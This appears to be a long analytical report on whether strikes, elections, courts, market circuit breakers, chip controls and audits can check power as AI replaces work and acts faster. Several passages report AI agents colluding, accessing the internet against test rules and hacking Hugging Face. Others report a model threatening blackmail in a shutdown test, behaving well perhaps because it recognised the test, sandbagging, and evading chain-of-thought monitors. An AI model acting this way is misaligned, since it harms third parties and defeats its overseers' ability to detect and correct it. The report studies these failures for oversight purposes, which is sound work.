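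Pensioners are a different kind of counterexample, because they keep political power without working. Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that older Americans were once less politically active than younger ones. Social Security, the public pension, gave them a secure income and a shared interest in protecting it, and they became the country's most active voters. In 1981, the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees, and the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0.

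A payment from the state can therefore create a powerful group of voters instead of a helpless one. But American pensioners have allies who still work, including everyone who expects to retire and the pensioners' own children, some of whom are police and soldiers who would have to enforce a cancelled election. A comment published with Dwarkesh's *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power, and gives Europe's aristocracy as an example. But although falling land values hurt Britain's landowners from the 1870s, the House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911.

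These cases support a weaker claim than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Rulers who need people's money or service are more likely to give them rights, but organised citizens can keep those rights for decades after the need has shrunk. No ruler has yet been able to do without nearly everyone, so history cannot show how long rights would last under one who could.

### How much work had AI replaced by the autumn of 2026?

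Governments and companies still needed most people. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. In 2024, income and payroll taxes on individuals provided more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Responses to the same Census Bureau question showed the share of American firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to two August 2026 sources, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. A firm counts as a user even if only a few of its staff use AI.

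Large companies were moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The figure had been 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37 per cent. All these figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

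The clearest sign of AI replacing workers was among the young. In an August 2026 update to their study of payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers, and higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the gap.

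A company can shrink its workforce without dismissing anybody by hiring fewer beginners. Oakland's promise to retrain or move staff does not help graduates the city never hires, and people who were never hired cannot strike.

AI developers report the most replacement, but they are describing their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision.

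Even when Claude writes most of the code, engineers still decide what to build and check whether it works. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, September 2026). If people still limit how quickly software is released, a strike by Anthropic's engineers would disrupt much more than the 20 per cent of the code they still write. But the company could quickly come to need them less if Claude took over the decisions as well.

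### What could replace the power to stop work?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if they no longer worked. They could then tax the gains from automation and help those who had lost their jobs. This assumes that officials would carry out the voters' decisions, and that courts and police would act against officials who did not. The assumption is fair while those officials are people with different loyalties and careers, but much weaker if the same few companies supply the AI systems that count votes, draft laws and guard buildings.

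Others think property rights could protect people. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *48* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that property rights have lasted because they are so useful for coordination, and that very capable AI systems would want them too. On this view, people could live on what they owned, and AI systems would hesitate to take it because doing so would weaken a rule that also protected the AI systems.

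But a group can respect property among its own members and still rob outsiders. American settlers cared a great deal about their own land titles while their government took land from Native Americans. Property rights protect a weak owner only if someone strong enough is willing to enforce them. AI systems that never needed people as trading partners might be able to keep their own trade going by respecting only one another's property.

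Even owners whose property is secure could fall behind. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of British landowners during industrialization. Nobody took their estates, but factories were a new kind of capital with much higher returns, and industrialists who had started with less soon became richer than the landowners. Someone who owns a house and a pension fund in 2026 may likewise own little of whatever becomes most valuable later. A fund that bought shares in every new AI company would reduce this risk, but only if the companies had to sell to it.

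Many people have no capital. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace human labour would entrench those who already have power and weaken society's reasons to care about everyone else. Governments could respond by giving every citizen a payment or a stake. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares several such proposals, starting with a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everybody. One version would limit how much people could borrow against future payments, so that nobody could sign away a lifetime's income.

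Alaska has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend was ordinary public spending, which politicians could reduce. Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but later payments have usually been smaller than the old formula would have given.

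A share in a company can be safer than a payment, because a shareholder has a legal claim and usually a vote on who sits on the board. But most people who own shares through a fund leave the voting to its managers. If a national fund held a fifth of every large AI company, the people who chose the fund's managers would have the real power. Citizens would have leverage only if they could elect or remove those managers.

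Taxes on AI would at least keep money flowing to governments. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and produce. Developers usually charge by the token. At a rate of 10 per cent, a developer would owe 10 cents on each dollar of sales. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too. The firms that rent out computers would check the token counts and report them to the tax authorities. If they could not verify a developer's figures, they would inspect its system more closely.

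The plan depends on those computer firms being independent of the developers they check, and often they are not. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a firm that does both jobs, but that firm would then be reporting on itself. They also list people who run models on their own machines as an unsolved problem. They would tax only sales to final consumers, so a bank that replaced its clerks with an AI service would pay no tax on that service. This exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it leaves untaxed much of the replacement of workers that the tax is supposed to make up for.

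The tax would also raise little at first. If consumers spent $200 billion a year on AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise $20 billion, while American income and payroll taxes raised more than $4 trillion in 2024. The tax could replace a large part of that revenue only if AI became a much bigger part of the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues see a deeper problem with redistribution, which is that a government funded by AI companies no longer needs its citizens, even though they depend heavily on its payments. It could then threaten to stop paying anyone who protests. Redistribution can make people comfortable without giving them power. Many Saudi citizens, for example, receive public jobs and subsidies from a state that holds no national elections.

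A law could make that threat harder to carry out by paying everyone automatically and letting courts order the money released. The courts would still need officials willing to obey them. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax while they still have reasons to, and the same argument applies to elected fund managers and protected payments. In 2026 workers could still strike if a government refused these measures. A later government could repeal whatever the workers won, so workers would also need to keep some control over the people, or the machines, that enforce the law.

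## Can checks that take years restrain power that acts in hours?

Strikes, lawsuits and elections take time to work, and a power holder can do a lot of damage in the meantime. The Flint strikers reached an agreement after about six weeks, but the best-known antitrust cases took years.

| Check | Period measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Flint strike | First occupation to agreement with GM | 44 days |
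| US House election | One election to the next | 2 years |
| US presidential election | One election to the next | 4 years |
| Google search case | Filing to ruling | Almost 4 years |
| Google search case | Filing to order on remedies | Almost 5 years |
| Standard Oil case | Filing to Supreme Court ruling | 4½ years |
| AT&T case of 1974 | Filing to settlement | About 7 years |
| AT&T case of 1974 | Filing to break-up | About 9 years |

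The true delays in the lawsuits were longer, because the government sued long after the conduct began. Standard Oil, for example, already dominated refining three decades before the Supreme Court ruled against it.

Courts can move much faster in an emergency. Lawyers filed a suit on 15 March 2025, and that same day Judge James Boasberg, who later decided the Meta case, ordered the government to turn back planes taking Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador. The planes landed there anyway, and the men spent four months in the prison.

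The damage done before a check takes effect depends on how fast the power holder acts. Suppose it does r units of harm a day, the check takes T days, and a share u of the harm cannot be undone. The lasting harm is

r × T × u

If a power holder starts to act fifty times faster and the check on it doesn't speed up, it does fifty times as much lasting harm. Something like this happened in Australia in 2016, when the government automated its search for people it thought it had overpaid in benefits. Officials had been sending about 20,000 letters a year, and the new system sent about 20,000 a week. The government stopped using the method in November 2019, after a legal challenge, and agreed to cancel or refund about 470,000 debts. At the old pace, officials would have needed more than twenty years to send that many demands. Most of the money could be refunded, but a royal commission later heard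 that some people had killed themselves after receiving the demands.

A slow check can still be a good one if nearly all the harm can be undone. Customers who overpaid a monopolist for five years can win their money back in court. But no court can undo a death, or make a secret private again once thousands of people have copied it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges had to deal with very fast machines before most other institutions did. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

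At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of 500 large American companies. It used a program set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the contract's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but this time it took twenty minutes.

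Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price fell by about 3 per cent. Then, in about fifteen seconds, high-speed firms traded 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to rise. The exchange had chosen the trigger in advance, so nobody there had to make a decision in those five seconds.

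Individual shares had no common halt of this kind. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices fell sharply, and some firms then stayed out of the market. With so few traders left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. These separate pauses took buyers out of the market, while the exchange's pause had given them time to return.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. This reversed the most extreme losses, but someone whose shares had sold for half their earlier value got nothing back.

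The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), pointed out that the fund company's order made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in the contract. In April 2015 prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. The sentence came almost ten years after the crash, whereas the automatic control had worked in seconds.

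### The limits that followed

In June 2010 the exchanges began to halt trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a group of former regulators and economists, supported this rule in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), but noted that a single mistaken trade could set off a halt. The committee also worried that the Chicago exchange's five-second pause might be too short if bad news had caused the fall, because people would need time to check and restart their systems.

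A system called "limit up-limit down" replaced the halts in April 2013. It stops shares from trading outside a band around their recent price, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of that band. The band is normally 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most others, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

The regulators also changed the rule that halts the whole stock market. It had not stopped trading on 6 May because it required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered a halt. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* reports that the SEC lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent. The market fell that far four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

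The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the price bands permanent. It cites research by SEC economists, who found, using some methods but not others, that the bands reduced sudden temporary price swings more than the earlier halts had. On 24 August 2015, however, the bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in the same few hundred shares and funds, and the exchanges had to change how trading restarted. The bands work within seconds, but putting them in place took almost three years, and correcting them took several more.

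### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they began to exchange messages and look for ways to cheat on the test. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

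| Date | Event | Time from start of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for others | 60 days before |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access | About 6 weeks before |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage the agents caused | 6 days before |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | 3 days before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Start |
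| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days after |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 days after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 days after |

The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than fifty agents had posted within a few hours of the first message on the new board. After one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using the method within hours.

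The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). At thirty seconds each, a person would need about 73 eight-hour days to read them all. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought it should not attack a real company's systems. Another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

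*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a repeated loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. OpenAI lost most of its time on the first step. Sixty-eight days passed between the first message and the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents with the attack one day later. The team that had noticed something in May had not made its importance clear to the managers who dealt with the July outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In the Google case, the slow step was deciding what to do.

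Hugging Face noticed the activity sooner. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its 21 July statement that Hugging Face's staff and security software had already stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords, but it was harder to undo the agents' copying of private test data into a public collection.

The outside investigators received no payment from OpenAI and could read the agents' recorded reasoning. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates left out the warning signs in May, and the investigators' agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

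### Checks before and after the harm

The committee that studied the 2010 crash wanted regulators of fast markets to make rules in advance rather than react afterwards. Requiring approval or setting an automatic limit can stop an act before it does harm. A trial or an election comes later, but fear of one may make people more careful.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell explained when the fear of being sued is too weak. A company takes too little care if it expects to escape a lawsuit, or if it could cause more damage than it can afford to pay for. A developer worth $50 billion, for example, would lose no more in court after a $500 billion disaster than after a $50 billion one. Shavell thought safety rules worked better in such cases, as long as the regulator knew enough about the risk.

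The sedative thalidomide shows how much difference an approval requirement can make. A West German company began to sell it in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It injured about 10,000 babies worldwide before the company withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved the drug, so fewer than twenty American children are known to have been injured. German prosecutors put the company's managers on trial in 1968, but the case ended two years later without a verdict.

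Approvals also delay useful products. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Sam Peltzman estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the requirement more than halved the number of new drugs and did patients more harm than good. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but a government that made every AI model wait for approval would still face Peltzman's objection.

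An automatic halt is less disruptive because it interrupts only the cases that trigger it. But it needs something to measure. An exchange can watch prices, and every order passes through its computers. AI agents may work on many companies' machines at once, and no single number shows whether they are doing harm.

OpenAI's tests could still have had fairly simple triggers. In many of them, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, so any sign of either meant something was wrong. A control that stopped the test at the first sign might have acted in May. OpenAI has since promised more automated monitoring and wants safeguards that work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

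The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies would be slower than such a control. Holland & Knight report that he compared them with the government supervisors who work inside large American banks, and that the evaluators would report incidents as they happened. Such reporting might have shortened the weeks between the first warnings and the alert, but it probably would not have stopped an attack that hundreds of agents joined within hours.

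Whoever controls an automatic halt can also weaken it. An exchange has a strong reason to stop a crash, because investors may otherwise take their business elsewhere. But a developer that halts its own test loses time to its competitors, so it may be tempted to set the threshold for halting too high.

### Chips, electricity and building permits

AI systems can act in seconds, but the computers they run on take months or years to make and install, which gives slow institutions something to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, sets out this argument. Officials can find a large data centre and count its chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell to a particular buyer, none of which is easy with software. The supply chain also has chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most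 advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

Training a large model also takes long enough for someone to intervene. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. To reach the threshold, it needs

10²⁶ / (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds

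or about 58 days. A regulator who learned of the training in its first week would have time to ask a judge to stop it. Once the model is finished, anyone who gets hold of its files can copy them in hours.

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ calculations using an eighth as many, and the law would not cover the new model.

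Controls on chips can also come late. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer, soon offered Chinese customers versions that stayed just within the limits, and the government took a year to ban those. By then many were in China, where the developer DeepSeek later used some to train a model that surprised American competitors.

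Developers need electricity and land, which gives local officials similar power over them. In August 2026, with voters angry about data centres, Texas paused approvals of new grid connections for them. A state can do this quickly because nobody can connect to the grid without permission. But a pause does not affect data centres already running, and some permits still got through in Texas. A 2025 Texas law could work faster in a crisis. It requires new data centres and other very large users to let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency, although the law is meant to prevent blackouts.

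Developers can sometimes avoid the grid or build faster than officials expect. Elon Musk's AI company said it had set up a large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using on-site gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. Limits on new chips or buildings would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on computers OpenAI already had.

### Does AI spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up?

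The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions have more time than the speed of AI research suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. The last step can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new software especially slowly, and regulators often require them to be careful.

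Census Bureau figures are consistent with this view, since they show that most American firms did not yet use AI. Slow adoption would give unions time to negotiate and legislatures time to pass laws before AI replaced most workers.

But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone outside OpenAI having to adopt anything. Likewise, a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to modernise. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security can deal with both dangers. They recommend giving AI systems only the access they need and installing automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. This advice is sensible, but someone has to follow it before the attack.

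Competition between developers also moves quickly. According to Epoch AI, the lead among AI models changed about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. The Google search case took about 250 weeks from filing to remedies, long enough for the lead to change about 36 times at that rate. A monopoly case against the developer leading at the start would probably look out of date by the end. But these changes also suggest that no developer has kept a lasting lead, so there is less need for such a case.

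AI could shorten the time available by speeding up the research behind new models, as Amodei says it has begun to do. Suppose a new model normally takes twelve months of work, and AI does a share s of that work in almost no time. The rest takes

12 × (1 − s) months

Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of research. If a new model normally takes a year and AI did that share of the research instantly, the next model would take about nine months, which would make regulators' work only a little harder. If the share rose to 90 per cent, the next model would take about five weeks, and a developer might finish twenty models in the two years it took to pass a law.

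The calculation probably overstates the gain so far, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR gave programmers real tasks and randomly chose which ones allowed AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the result is better evidence about self-reports than about what AI can do now.

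AI systems that do research still have to run experiments, which need chips. So even if a strike by researchers became less of a threat to developers, a government that could cut off the supply of chips would have more leverage.

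## Can anyone check a power whose workings cannot be read?

OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face, although it owned the computers and could read every message. Outsiders have much less access, and they face three separate obstacles.

The law may let an organisation keep its workings secret, as trade-secret law does for companies and classification does for governments. Even without legal protection, an organisation can be closed to outsiders because only its staff know who decided what and where the records are. An AI model may be unreadable even to its developer, because training sets billions of numbers that no person chose.

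The rejected loan applicant could run into all of these. The company that sold the software can refuse to disclose its formula, the bank may not say who approved it, and the engineers may not know why the software turned her down. A judge can order the company to hand over the formula and the bank's managers to testify, but a court order can't produce an explanation if the engineers don't have one.

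### How Congress opened the intelligence agencies

In March 1971 activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. One document mentioned COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had illegally spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an inquiry under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho.

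The Church Committee had about 150 staff and the power to demand documents and testimony, and it interviewed around 800 people. It found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. It also found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters in New York over twenty years, and that telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of Americans' international telegrams for three decades. Almost none of the senders could have complained, because they did not know.

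The agencies could not simply refuse to cooperate, because Congress approved their budgets. The committee could also publish its findings, and in November 1975 it released its report on plots to assassinate foreign leaders even though President Ford had asked it to keep the report secret. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it required the government to get warrants from a special court before wiretapping suspected foreign agents in the United States.

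The permanent committees proved weaker when their members could not speak publicly about what they knew. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew that the agency was collecting phone records in bulk, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

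### How investors got to see the accounts

Before 1933, American companies could tell their investors very little, as Standard Oil did. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold new shares or bonds to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. In 1934 Congress created the SEC and required regular reports from companies already listed on stock exchanges. Investors could sue directors and accountants over false statements.

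Congress considered using government auditors instead. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Arthur Carter, who led New York's accountants, argued that his profession could do the work. Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. Congress let each company choose and pay its own auditor.

Relying on auditors' consciences did not always work. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect the auditors.

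Economists disagree about how much the 1930s laws helped. George Stigler, Galbraith's early critic, compared new shares sold before and after the laws in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) and found that investors had done little better under the SEC. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen ran a cleaner test in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), using a 1964 law that extended the disclosure rules to many companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the companies it affected most gained 11.5 to 22.1 per cent more than shares in comparable companies. Investors evidently thought that managers who had to publish accounts would do more for shareholders.

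### Waiting for complaints

The Church Committee began work after a burglary and a newspaper story, whereas an auditor comes every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named these two approaches in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, and political scientists still use their terms. In "fire-alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and investigates when they do. In "police-patrol" oversight, it routinely inspects what government agencies do.

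McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer alarms. The people an agency has harmed search for problems at their own expense, and members of Congress win gratitude by helping them. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that routine inspection earns politicians few votes, while a scandal makes headlines. Complaints can be false, and *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when legislators can learn from them. A legislator can learn more from a complaint if the person making it would lose something by lying.

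Alarms fail when people cannot tell that anyone has harmed them. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects N applicants, and each has a chance q of realising it and complaining. If they find out independently, the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If 5,000 applicants are wronged and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, q, of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is more than 99 per cent. But the regulator should expect only about five complaints, and each may look like an ordinary dispute. If applicants can't see how the bank treated anyone else, q may be zero, in which case no one will complain, however many are wronged.

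An inspector can find errors without relying on what the victims know. If 5 per cent of the bank's rejections are wrong and she can recognise a wrong one, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 60 rejections. Brazil used the same principle when it chose towns to audit by lottery. The inspector must choose the sample herself, because the bank could leave out the wrong rejections.

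### The hospital workers who asked for notice

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked hospitals to tell it whenever they expected to use AI. This was much less than an inspection, but secrecy helped to defeat the request. The union was negotiating for 14,000 health workers at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The law bars these workers from striking and sends their disputes to arbitration, so the union could only try to persuade the arbitrators.

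On 17 August 2026 a three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston refused, holding that the contract's existing article on technological change already covered AI. The board, as quoted by Global News, also thought notice would be too "onerous" because AI was everywhere in high-tech equipment and "often guarded as intellectual property by third parties".

The board's objection to the wording had some merit, because a hospital may not know whether a new scanner contains AI, and few workers would want a letter about every scanner. A duty to report only software that assigns, monitors or assesses staff would have been much easier to meet. But the board's reasoning lets a supplier's secrecy limit what an employer must tell its workers, even though the supplier has no contract with those workers. Hospitals choose what to buy, and 57 of them together could refuse equipment whose maker would not say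 whether it contained AI, but the union could not make them do so.

### What researchers can read inside a model

Even if a court ordered the maker to disclose everything about such software, the hospital might still not understand it. AI developers partly address this by reading a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes to itself in ordinary language while working on a problem. But a model can leave things out of these notes, and much of its computation never appears in words.

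In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a way to read some of the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and revises them in stages called layers, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word. For each earlier layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in its numbers would change the last layer's numbers at that point and later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand sample texts to get one table, J. To read the numbers h at that layer, they calculate

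word scores = W × norm(J × h)

where "norm" rescales the numbers and W is the model's own table for turning its final numbers into a score for every word. The top scores belong to words the model is inclined to produce sooner or later, even if it never does. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to a single text.

The researchers then tested whether these patterns affect what the model does. They gave it the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active, though the word appears in neither the phrase nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

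Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never responded with blackmail. But its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed them, it sometimes threatened the executive. Worryingly, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. The experiment does not prove that it did, because suppressing the patterns could also have changed the model's behaviour for other reasons.

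An inspector could not yet rely on the method. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and it can name only concepts that the model stores as a single word or part of a word. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results are mostly noise. In another test, the method found words such as "secretly" and "fraud" inside a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code. The researchers already knew what was wrong with that model, but an inspector would not. An inspector would also need the model's internal numbers, which developers of closed models do not share. Outsiders can test the method on open models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has reproduced some of the findings on one.

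Training can also change what the lens picks up. Anthropic trained a model on what it should say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. Afterwards the model behaved less dishonestly in the tests, and the lens picked up patterns for words such as "honest" while it worked. This is encouraging if the patterns drive the behaviour, as they seemed to here. But a developer that trained its models until the lens showed nothing alarming might produce some that look honest without being so.

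### A model that became harder to monitor

The written notes are also becoming less dependable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It could do badly on an evaluation without being caught when OpenAI's testers told it to, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

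OpenAI also reported that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI had also found that Astra could evade its monitors, so fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Less misbehaviour may well be the explanation, because the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. The company concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

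Astra uses a "looped" design, which can pass its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared competitors would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning "fragile".

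There can also be too much material for people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

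### Is conduct enough?

Courts and voters judge people without being able to read their minds. A jury infers what a defendant intended from what he did, and in some cases the law applies regardless of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that even an employer who did not intend to discriminate could not use hiring tests that excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, unless the tests were related to the job. An investigator can check a bank's lending program in the same way, without reading its code, by submitting thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's race and comparing the decisions.

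Judging a power by its conduct works less well when it behaves differently under observation. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by driving the cars with measuring equipment attached. They did not need to read the software, because it did not detect that these drives were tests.

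Sonnet 4.5 may have done something similar in the blackmail test, though nobody designed it to. Inspectors could respond as the researchers in West Virginia did, by examining what models do in real work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that inspectors must also start much earlier, because testing the finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which involved agents OpenAI was using internally. The paper also points out that risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

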